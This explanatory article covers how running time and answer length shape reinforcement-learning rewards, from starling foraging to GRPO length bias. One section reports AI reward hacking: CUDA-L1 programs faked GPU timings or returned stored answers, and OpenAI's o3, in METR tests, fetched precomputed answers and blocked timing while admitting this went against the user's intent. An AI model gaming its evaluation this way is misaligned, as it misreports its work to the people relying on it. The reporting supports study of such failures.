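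The birds' preference can leave them with less food. In an earlier experiment, starlings strongly preferred the mixture of 2.5 and 60.5 seconds to a fixed delay of 20 seconds. With the trial timings of the 1996 study, that choice would give them about 15% less food per second. In *Risky Theories* (1996), Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of animals choosing between steady and variable food sources, and found that animals, not only starlings, consistently preferred the variable option when the variation was in the delay.

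It is less clear why animals behave this way. One theory is that a delayed reward is worth less because something may interrupt the wait, but these starlings had been through thousands of trials that always ended in food. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that the birds ignore the wait after feeding because wild animals rarely have to wait after a meal before choosing again. Using the wrong average may also do little harm in nature, because the two averages give similar results unless some delays are very short.

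A designer can build both habits into an artificial agent by dividing each payoff by the delay before it and leaving out the reset between episodes. An agent given this reward would learn to prefer the same mixture of delays.

### When to stop

The time between episodes also determines when an agent should stop a task with diminishing returns. Suppose that the total gain after T steps is

100 × (1 − e^(−T/10))

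The gain is 9.5 after one step, 63 after ten and 95 after thirty. If the designer divides the gain by the number of steps T alone, the ratio is highest after one step, at 9.5, and falls to 6.3 after ten, so the agent does best to stop after the first step.

If it takes 5 steps to reach the next task, the reward rate is the gain divided by T + 5. Stopping after one step gives a rate of only 1.6, because the agent spends most of its time between tasks. The rate peaks at 4.24 when the agent stops near step 8.6, having collected about 58% of the possible gain. If it works for 30 steps, the rate falls to 2.7.

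The average reward rate, counting the time between tasks, peaks when the gain from working one more step equals that average. Continuing raises the average while the gain per step is above it and lowers the average once the gain falls below. The biologist Eric Charnov published this rule in 1976 as the marginal value theorem, for animals that feed in one patch after another. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, sets out the theorem's conditions, which include a gain that eventually levels off and an animal that already knows what each patch offers.

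The best stopping point comes later if the gap between tasks is longer.

| Steps between tasks | Best step to stop | Share of possible gain | Reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At once | Close to 0% | Close to 10 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 34% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 58% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 20.9 | 88% | 1.2 |

Wolfe reports in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* that in laboratory versions of berry picking, people too stay longer in a patch when the journey to the next one takes longer.

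Dinkelbach's method finds the stopping point quickly. With a gap of 5 steps and a first guess of ρ = 1, the agent should work until the gain per step falls to 1, which happens at step 23. That policy has a rate of 3.21. Working until the gain per step falls to 3.21 gives a rate of 4.15, and one more round gives 4.24.

Discounting leads to a similar rule. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that an agent collecting a single reward should wait as long as the reward grows faster, in percentage terms, than the discount shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, an agent that collects its whole gain when it stops should wait until about step 24, when it has 91% of the possible gain. Making it stop at step 8.6 would require a γ of about 0.93. Maximising the reward rate makes the agent equally impatient without a discount factor, and automatically makes it less impatient if the gap becomes longer.

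Leaving 42% of each task undone makes sense if the agent is picking berries and the next bush is full, but not if it is working on a report or a repair that has no value until it is complete. For such tasks, the designer should give no reward for partial progress, so the gain stays at zero until the task is finished.

### A rate that rejects a risky bet

Whether maximising a rate favours boldness depends on which quantity the rate measures. Baumann and colleagues consider an agent that starts with 100 units of money and can stake any share of its wealth on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%.

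If the agent stakes everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss, in either order, turn 100 into 90. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four leave the agent with less than it started with. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,150, while an agent with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5 left. A few extremely lucky runs account for the high average.

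Because each round multiplies the agent's wealth, the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of the multiplier:

½ × ln 1.5 + ½ × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

The wealth of a typical agent therefore shrinks by about 5% per round. An agent that maximises growth per round refuses the bet at full stake. It does better to stake a quarter of its wealth each time, which grows its wealth by about 0.6% per round. Staking more than half loses money in the long run.

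Tannira and Bettencourt give a general formula for such cases. When wealth grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, its effective growth rate is g − ησ²/2, where η measures risk aversion. Using logarithms corresponds to η = 1, so the coin game, with g = 0.05 and σ = 0.45, has an effective growth rate of about −0.05, close to the exact figure. The growth rate includes a penalty for volatility that the rate of expected gain leaves out.

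Baumann and colleagues warn that ordinary methods for maximising average reward would still stake everything, because they maximise the expected money gained per round. The algorithm PPO, trained on the ordinary sum of rewards, did somewhat better than staking everything but still lost money. Two other methods learned to make money. One learns a transformation of wealth, similar in purpose to the logarithm, and rewards the change in the transformed value. The other estimates growth from the geometric mean of recent results within a single run. Researchers have so far tried both methods only on simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

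## Measured seconds as a training signal

Most of the examples so far counted time in steps. For an agent that writes and runs programs, one step may take a second and the next may train a model for ten minutes. Designers of such agents often measure time with a clock and use the seconds in the reward. This creates problems that a step count does not have. Quick programs return their results first, which can bias training, and a program may be able to interfere with the clock.

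### Charging each program for its running time

Tian and Yang call their method Reward-rate Policy Gradient, or RPG. They used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to write machine-learning programs. Each program counts as one action. The agent sees a description of the task and, after the first round, one of its own earlier programs with its score and running time. It then writes a new program. Each round has 128 attempts and goes as follows:

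1. Run every program and record its score r and its running time δ in seconds.
2. Estimate the reward rate ρ from past attempts.
3. Give each working program the reward r − ρδ.
4. Use PPO to make programs more likely if they earned more than expected, and less likely if they earned less.
5. Rank the stored programs by r − ρδ, and give the best ones to the agent to revise in the next round.

To estimate ρ, RPG keeps running totals of reward and time and fits a statistical model to them. At each update it multiplies the weight of older evidence by 0.3, so the estimate follows the agent as it improves. It then simulates 1,000 batches from the model, divides each batch's total reward by its total time, and takes the 95th percentile of these rates. Using a high percentile moves the estimate above the average rate, towards the rate of the agent's better choices.

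RPG subtracts a time penalty from each score because dividing the score by its running time can favour the wrong action. One of Tian and Yang's simulated tests includes a situation where a slow action earns 1.80 in 2 units of time and a quick one earns 1.00 in 1 unit. Division favours the quick action, 1.00 to 0.90. But the agent earns less in other situations, so its overall rate might be 0.5 per unit of time. Subtracting 0.5 for each unit then favours the slow action, with 1.80 − 1.00 = 0.80 against 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The slow action is better at any overall rate below 0.8, because its extra unit of time earns 0.80, more than the agent earns per unit on average.

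A method from 2007 finds the best rate by comparing every possible policy. Choosing among 31 actions in each of four situations gives more than 920,000 policies, and a language model can write far more programs than that. In the simulated tests, estimating the rate from past choices did about as well as the 2007 method or better, without comparing every policy.

### What the gains of 19.2% and 85.7% measure

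Tian and Yang tested RPG on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark made from past machine-learning competitions. Each program could run for up to 10 minutes, or 20 minutes for four of the tasks. The baseline was the same model, trained on the score alone. They trained both versions three times on each task.

For each task, they followed chains of successive revisions and compared the average score of the two versions after the same total running time. They expressed the difference as a percentage of the baseline's score, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 would count as a 20% gain. After they dropped the tasks with the highest and lowest gains, the average gain across the other 20 was 19.2%. This figure measures how much scores improved within a time budget and does not directly measure how much faster the programs ran.

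This measure favours quick programs, because a chain of 5-second programs fits 40 attempts into 200 seconds and a chain of 20-second programs only 10. That is reasonable if computing time is scarce, but the measure doesn't show that RPG would find better programs with unlimited time. In one example, where the task was to identify who wrote passages from horror stories, the quicker program was also better. The baseline's program took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while RPG's simpler program took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

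The comparison also changes two things at once, because RPG penalises time both in the reward and in choosing which programs the agent will revise, while the baseline ignores time in both. Some of the gain may come from starting the agent from better programs.

The second test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs, the processors used for most machine learning. The model must reach a loss, or prediction error, of 3.28 or lower. The agent described one change to an existing training program, and a stronger model wrote the code. After the same running time, RPG's margin below 3.28 was 85.7% larger than the baseline's. A large percentage can correspond to a small difference in loss. Both rewards give little or no credit for going below 3.25, and if RPG had reached 3.25, the baseline would have been at about 3.264. The test had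 two runs of ten training steps each.

The NanoGPT baseline already rewarded speed, so this test compared two ways of weighing time against loss. The baseline used a fixed trade-off, in which each 0.001 reduction in loss below the target was worth 20 seconds. In RPG, the trade-off depends on the estimated reward rate. The main part of the reward is how far the loss falls below 10, so a program that reaches 3.28 in 10 minutes has a rate of 6.72/600, or 0.0112 per second. Below the target, a further drop of 0.001 adds about 0.101 to the reward, which at that rate is worth 9 seconds. The rate estimate excludes the bonuses for passing the target so that they cannot inflate the value of a second.

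### Why a crash can beat a working program

When the reward includes a time penalty, a program that crashes on its first line can earn a higher reward than programs that fail later, and even than programs that work. Its score is 0, so without further rules its reward is −ρδ, which is almost zero.

Suppose that ρ is 0.05 per second and the time limit is 600 seconds.

| Program | Score | Seconds | Reward without the remedy | Reward with the remedy |
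|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, quick | 0.8 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Works, slower but better | 0.9 | 30 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Crashes at the end | 0 | 30 | −1.50 | −40 |
| Crashes on the first line | 0 | 0.1 | −0.005 | −40 |

Without the remedy, the immediate crash beats the highest-scoring program. This will happen often, because the charge is based on the agent's usual reward rate. If ρ equals the average rate of the working programs, their rewards after the charge sum to zero, so an immediate crash does about as well as a typical working program. If ρ is above that average, as RPG's estimate is meant to be, the crash does better than a typical working program.

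Tian and Yang's remedy treats every failure as if it had used the full time limit and subtracts a further penalty of 10, so each failure in the example earns −0.05 × 600 − 10 = −40. Scores are never negative, so the worst possible working program, with a score of 0 after the full 600 seconds, earns −30. Every working program now earns more than every failed one. The remedy has a similar effect to counting repair time, since a failure lowers the reward by much more than the seconds it used would on their own.

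The remedy also makes the agent cautious. In the example, a change that raises the risk of a crash by 10 percentage points lowers the expected reward by about 4, while scores range only from 0 to 1. Under the baseline, which also subtracts 10 for a failure, the same change lowers the expected reward by only about 1. With the remedy, the agent would do best to write simple programs that almost always run.

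All failures also receive the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from getting most of a program right. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) addressed this in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* by giving partial credit. A complete failure received −10, and each stage the program completed, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1, so a program that failed late received more than one that failed immediately.

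### How quick programs can get more updates

The same study by Yang and colleagues shows that training can favour speed even if the reward ignores time. To save time, many training systems are asynchronous, meaning that several machines run programs at once and the learner updates the policy as results arrive. Yang and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on similar competition tasks. In one, the agent had to predict whether online requests for free pizza would succeed. The average running time fell sharply during training, and the agent settled on a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second, although slower methods scored higher.

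Yang and colleagues explain this with a count of results. Suppose the policy chooses action x with probability π(x), and the action takes Δt seconds. In a training period of T seconds, they estimate that the learner receives

π(x) × T / Δt

results from that action. If a 10-second program and a 100-second program are equally likely, 1,000 seconds of training bring in 50 results from the first and 5 from the second. Now suppose that the quick program does 0.1 better than the agent expected, and the slow one 0.5 better. The quick program contributes 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the updates and the slow one 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The worse program gets twice the push.

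The correction multiplies each update by the program's duration. The contributions become 50 × 10 × 0.1 = 50 and 5 × 100 × 0.5 = 250, so the better program now contributes five times as much, in proportion to its advantage. Waiting for every program to finish before updating the policy would be simpler, but most machines would sit idle while the slowest program ran.

The formula holds only if a fixed share of the machines is always working on each kind of program. If each machine picks a program at random whenever it finishes the last one, the counts even out in the long run. A machine that is equally likely to pick either program will complete about ten of each in 1,100 seconds. Training can still favour quick programs in that case, because their results arrive first and can shift the policy before the slow ones finish, and because slow programs are more likely to hit the time limit and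 return no score. But multiplying every update by duration would then give slow programs too much weight. A designer can tell which case applies by comparing how often the policy chooses each kind of program with how often the learner receives results from that kind.

With the correction, the agent found slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Its programs still tended to get faster during training. Either the correction did not remove all of the bias, or fast programs had other advantages, such as being less likely to time out.

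### Telling the agent how much time it has

A designer can give the agent a time limit and let it decide how to use the time, instead of penalising it for every second. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way in *Timely Machine*. Each task had a limit in seconds, and the model could check a timer as it worked.

They measured seconds because answer length is a poor guide to how long an agent takes when it also has to wait for tools. In tests on text-based adventure games, the best model size depended on that wait. With no delay after each move, a model with 8 billion parameters beat larger ones in one of the games because it could make more moves in the same time. With a delay of about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best because it chose better moves.

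Their reward has three cases:

- An answer after the limit earns 0.
- A wrong answer within the limit earns a small fixed amount.
- A correct answer within the limit earns that amount, the reward for being correct, and a bonus of λ × sin(π/2 × t/T).

Here t is the time used, T is the limit and λ sets the size of the bonus. A correct answer earns more if it comes later, which is the opposite of early weighting. Using half the allowed time earns 71% of the full bonus, and using 90% earns 99%. The curve flattens near the limit so that the agent has little reason to risk running over. Going from 90% to 95% of the allowed time adds less than 0.01λ, so a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of being late would cancel the gain, whatever the value of λ.

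The bonus depends only on the clock, so an agent that had finished its work could earn more by stalling. The trained model did not stall in the one full example that Ma and colleagues print. It had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem and answered correctly after 1.36. Its reasoning also grew longer when it had a larger time budget, while the original model's reasoning hardly changed in length, but we can't tell from length alone whether the extra reasoning was useful.

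The table shows how often different versions of the model finished within three quarters of the model's usual time. Ma and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples that kept to a time limit, then continued with reinforcement learning, either with the time budget or with an ordinary reward that ignored time.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
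| After worked examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Then ordinary reward | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Then time-budget reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The time-budget reward added nothing on MATH, and its gain of 6.7 points on AIME is two problems out of 30. But the model kept what it had learned from the examples when trained with the time-budget reward, and lost much of it when trained with the ordinary reward.

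The final model also answered some problems incorrectly despite finishing them in time. On MATH, it finished 56% of the problems in time and solved 52%. On the harder AIME problems, it finished 53.3% in time but solved only 33.3%, while the original model solved 26.7%.

The harm from rewarding speed depends on what the agent could do with more time. In the adventure games, larger budgets led to clearly higher scores. In four machine-learning tasks they made little difference, because the first few programs usually determined the result. The machine-learning tasks resemble the ones Tian and Yang used, which suggests that rewarding speed was relatively safe there but might do more harm in a task that needs long exploration.

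### A reward that adds up to the waiting time

Sometimes the designer wants to reduce time itself. *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale* (Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that assigns employees to cases, such as loan applications. Each case needs a series of activities, and employees differ in how quickly they complete them. The goal is to minimise the average cycle time, the time from a case's arrival to its completion.

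The obvious reward is a penalty equal to the cycle time whenever a case is completed, but in early experiments the agent did not learn effectively from it. Lo Bianco and colleagues attribute this to the long delay between an assignment and its penalty, and to the many assignments that bring no immediate reward. A case that the agent never completes also brings no penalty, so the agent can gain by leaving slow cases open unless the designer also penalises unfinished cases at the end.

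Lo Bianco and colleagues instead charge the agent continuously. Between any two events, the penalty is the number of open cases multiplied by the time that passes. Suppose one case is open from hour 0 to hour 3 and another from hour 1 to hour 5. Their cycle times are 3 and 4 hours, or 7 in total. The penalties are:

- 1 case × 1 hour = 1, from hour 0 to hour 1
- 2 cases × 2 hours = 4, from hour 1 to hour 3
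- 1 case × 2 hours = 2, from hour 3 to hour 5.

These also add up to 7. The two totals always agree, because each case adds one hour of penalty for every hour it is open. For unfinished cases, both totals include the time up to the end of the episode. The agent doesn't control how many cases arrive, so the policy with the smallest total penalty also has the shortest average cycle time.

Under this reward, closing a case early in the episode reduces the total penalty more than closing it late, because it removes more hours of waiting. The early weighting here matches the goal exactly, since customers actually wait those hours. The match requires γ = 1 and multiplying the penalty by the time between events. If the agent were penalised for each open case at every decision without that multiplication, its return would depend on how many decisions it made.

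Lo Bianco and colleagues tested the agent in five simulated workplaces, four based on records of real work and one on synthetic data. The table compares it with two simple rules: handle cases in order of arrival, or give each activity to the employee who is fastest at it on average.

| Workplace | Order of arrival | Fastest employee | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, older records | 14.8 hours | 5.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
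| Loan applications, newer records | 9.8 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Synthetic training data | 48.6 hours | 38.4 hours | 37.9 hours |
| University office | 31.9 hours | 24.5 hours | 23.5 hours |
| Machinery production | 52.4 hours | 42.9 hours | 42.6 hours |

The agent's advantage over the fastest-employee rule was statistically significant in both loan workplaces and the university office, where it cut the average cycle time by 4% to 10%. The agent also used a new way of representing the workplace, so the results do not show how much the reward contributed.

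### Programs that falsify the timing

The task-assignment agent works in a simulation and cannot access the simulation's clock. An agent that writes programs may have access to the clock that times them, because the programs often run on the same machine as the timing code. An agent with this access can earn a higher reward by lowering the measured time without making the computation faster.

This happened on a large scale when Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to speed up 250 GPU programs. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. Halving the measured time doubles this reward, and it grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero, so a false timing can earn far more than any real improvement. In an early version, 82 of the 250 programs did some of their work where the timer did not record it, and the average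 speedup appeared to be 18-fold. After Li and colleagues corrected the timing and added other defences, the final system's average speedup was 3.12-fold and its median was 1.42-fold.

The agent found other ways to earn the reward. Some programs put off the computation until the timer had stopped, some made the problem smaller, and some returned stored answers from earlier runs. A program that shrinks the problem does finish sooner, so accurate timing won't catch it. The evaluator also has to check that the program did the whole task.

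Timings can mislead a learner even when no program interferes with them. Li and colleagues found that the same program could take noticeably different times on different runs, which made training less stable. They therefore gave each candidate its own GPU and timed it repeatedly for 30 minutes. This uses a lot of GPU time, but without it the learner may reinforce a program that only ran fast by chance.

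Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, found similar behaviour at the chip company NVIDIA. They ran an AI agent on 235 problems that involved speeding up GPU programs, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. That figure covers every kind of reward hacking they looked for, so the share with false timings may be smaller. They had already removed problems in which the agent could achieve a high speedup by exploiting ambiguous instructions.

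METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported another case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU program. The model's program fetched the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and prevented that system from measuring the real running time. The program therefore seemed correct and almost instantaneous. Misunderstanding the task does not explain this, because when METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered no 10 times out of 10.

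Across one large set of METR's tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate was higher because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, although the tasks may also have been harder.

These percentages are not directly comparable, since Li and colleagues counted final programs, Lin and colleagues counted submissions and METR counted runs. Only the CUDA-L1 experiment trained the model on measured speed, so it gives the most direct evidence that such a reward can teach a model to produce false timings. METR did not use the score to train o3 in its tests, and thinks it had learned to cheat during earlier training.

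Telling o3 not to cheat did little to help. METR added different instructions to a task about speeding up a training program and ran each version 20 times. Even when the instructions told o3 to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, it planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs.

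## Dividing by response length in language-model training

A language model writes one token at a time, so the length of an answer measures the time it took. Many training programs divide by that length when they calculate the network's update, after the reward is set. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no term for time, can therefore still train the model to write shorter or longer answers.

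### How GRPO spreads one score over an answer

The AI company DeepSeek used GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. PPO normally needs a second network to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several answers to the same question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the procedure:

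1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.
5. The program averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides by the answer's length, and then averages over the group.
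6. The learner makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table compares the push on each token when the program divides by the answer's own length and when it divides every answer by 1,000.

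| Answer | Advantage | Push per token, own length | Push per token, same divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing by the answer's own length reinforces each token of the short correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. It penalises each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. The division therefore favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones.

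### Why equal totals are not neutral

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. To raise the expected reward, the learner has to weight this whole sum by the answer's advantage, so every token gets the full advantage. Dividing by length has the same effect as replacing each answer's advantage with its advantage per token, although it may look fair because the weights on each answer's tokens then add up to the same total, 1 or −1.

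When a designer divides each episode's reward by its duration, long and short failures score the same if both earn 0. In GRPO a failure has a negative score, and dividing it by a larger length brings it closer to zero, so a long failure scores better than a short one.

Dividing by response length may make the model write longer wrong answers and learn less from long solutions. If it solves a hard problem in 10,000 tokens, each token gets a hundredth of the weight it would get in a 100-token solution with the same advantage. The division does not change the sign of the advantage, so it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

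### How large the effect is

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by response length may explain part of the growth. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum length, and does not divide by the standard deviation.

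When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, so the division does not explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was maintained. GRPO also lengthened a small Llama model's answers more than Dr. GRPO did.

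Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so these results do not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In a group of 16 answers, it multiplies the scores by about 4.1 if one answer is correct and by 2 if eight are.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining programs pack the text into blocks of equal length, so the division changes only the scale.

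In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first shrank and then grew substantially. When they trained the model only on its correct answers, neither type grew much. This suggests that training on wrong answers causes the lengthening, as expected from the arithmetic, but the experiment did not remove the division by length. The model trained only on correct answers also solved fewer test puzzles, 53.6% compared with 71.4% under GRPO.

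The size of the effect varies between models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares GRPO with DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. But GRPO training was stable on a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

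Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answers to the same question vary in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 110% of their average on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% on the other model. Dividing by length changes the relative weight of two answers by 20% if they have 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, but 60-fold if they have 100 and 6,000.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares what models learn from only their correct answers with what they learn from only their wrong ones. Dividing by response length could distort this comparison, because it favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends in performance. This rules out the division as the main cause of those trends,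 but it may still affect response length.

### Why GSPO can make answers shorter

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by response length has little effect in GRPO because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group do add up to zero, so the pulls towards short successes and long failures start with equal weight.

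They find a larger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation). GRPO and GSPO both keep each update small by ignoring text whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. GRPO checks each token separately, while GSPO checks the answer as a whole and drops all its tokens together, so it discards far more text. With the usual settings, GSPO also drops more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length gives the short ones more weight per token.

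In an experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, answers became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, with all other settings the same. Liu, Yin and colleagues then multiplied each answer's contribution in GSPO by its length, which cancels the division by length. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, this raised the average answer length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 59.2% to 76.3%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and accuracy from 11.2% to 13.9%.

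Removing the division therefore made answers shorter in GRPO and longer in GSPO. The direction of the change depends on whether wrong or correct answers influence the update more. The training questions also affect length. With GSPO, the image model's answers became shorter when it trained on one set of questions, but longer when the training also included a set of harder mathematics problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve. That is a reasonable first test, since the fix changes very little code. But a designer can't tell from average length alone whether the division is responsible, because harder questions also lead to longer answers. Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same questions is more informative.

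### Putting length into the reward

Removing the division only takes away an accidental preference about length. A designer who wants shorter answers can put length into the reward itself.

The simplest penalty treats easy and hard problems alike. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) analysed 3,000 problems with eight attempts each. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. With a single length limit, all eight attempts received the same score on about 52% of the problems, so those problems gave GRPO no training signal. Basing each problem's limit on the lengths of its own correct answers reduced that share to about 1%.

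Yet individual limits did not work better in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with both kinds of penalty and tested it on AMC, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.3% | 6,280 |
| Same penalty for every problem | 80.3% | 5,911 |
| Limit for each problem, best version | 83.0% | 5,996 |
| Limit for each problem, all training data | 79.2% | 6,264 |

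The differences in accuracy are within the sampling error of about four percentage points. The uniform penalty shortened the average answer by 5.9%, but the median answer became 7.7% longer, so the reduction came from the longest answers. In some of those, the model had become confident of the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Jayabahu and Adeleke explain the small effect by noting that a single score for an answer of thousands of tokens does not show where the model should have stopped.

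Another approach is to reduce the length penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) penalises only answers close to the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty for a correct answer by the share of attempts that solved the problem. Suppose the maximum is 16,000 tokens and the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the last 4,000. A correct answer of 14,000 tokens loses 0.5 if every attempt succeeds, but only 0.125 if a quarter of them do. A wrong answer of that length always loses 0.5.

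Their 15-billion-parameter model wrote answers 30% to 50% shorter than the original model's and was more accurate on four tests. The original had received no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the training. The researchers also used GSPO, which can shorten answers without any penalty.

A designer can also penalise length only in correct answers. RLOO-LP, the method from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same problem. With a penalty weight of 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. No correct answer earns less than 0.6, so even a very long one earns more than a wrong one. Ayoub and colleagues' discounting also reduces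 the reward only for correct answers.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAP, a method meant to train a model to cut the least useful parts of its reasoning. SWAP penalises a correct answer only if it is longer than the median correct answer to the same problem. It then divides the reasoning into steps and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. Steps that raise this probability little receive most of the penalty.

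The table compares methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 is much easier than the AIME competitions. L1-Max trains the model to stay within a fixed token budget, and Laser-D adapts the target length during training.

| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.0% | 3,743 | 52.3% | 10,579 | 37.5% | 11,076 |
| L1-Max | 92.0% | 2,134 | 44.5% | 4,139 | 31.4% | 4,093 |
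| Laser-D | 93.5% | 1,961 | 55.6% | 6,108 | 37.9% | 6,629 |
| SWAP | 93.6% | 1,573 | 56.5% | 5,744 | 38.1% | 5,598 |

The fixed budget lowered accuracy by one percentage point on MATH-500 but by six to eight points on AIME. SWAP and Laser-D used more tokens on the hard problems and kept or improved the original accuracy. SWAP used fewer tokens than Laser-D, but their accuracy was nearly the same, so this comparison gives little evidence that penalising individual steps makes a model more accurate.

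*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next, a task with no single correct answer. The training reward compares reasoning lengths only among predictions that pass a quality check, so a poor prediction earns no credit for brevity. Compared with training on quality alone, this reward cut the median reasoning length from 62 tokens to 14 and raised the share of good predictions from 73.2% to 78.6%. It also judged quality in more detail, so the shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

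### Why some runs collapse

A length penalty can work well for hundreds of training steps and then ruin the model. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports experiments in which Qwen3-1.7B received a bonus of up to 0.3 for a short correct answer. In some runs, the reward for wrong answers also depended on length, with a small weight. Each table cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens.

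| Training step | Correct answers only, first run | Correct answers only, second run | Wrong answers too, weight 0.01 | Wrong answers too, weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
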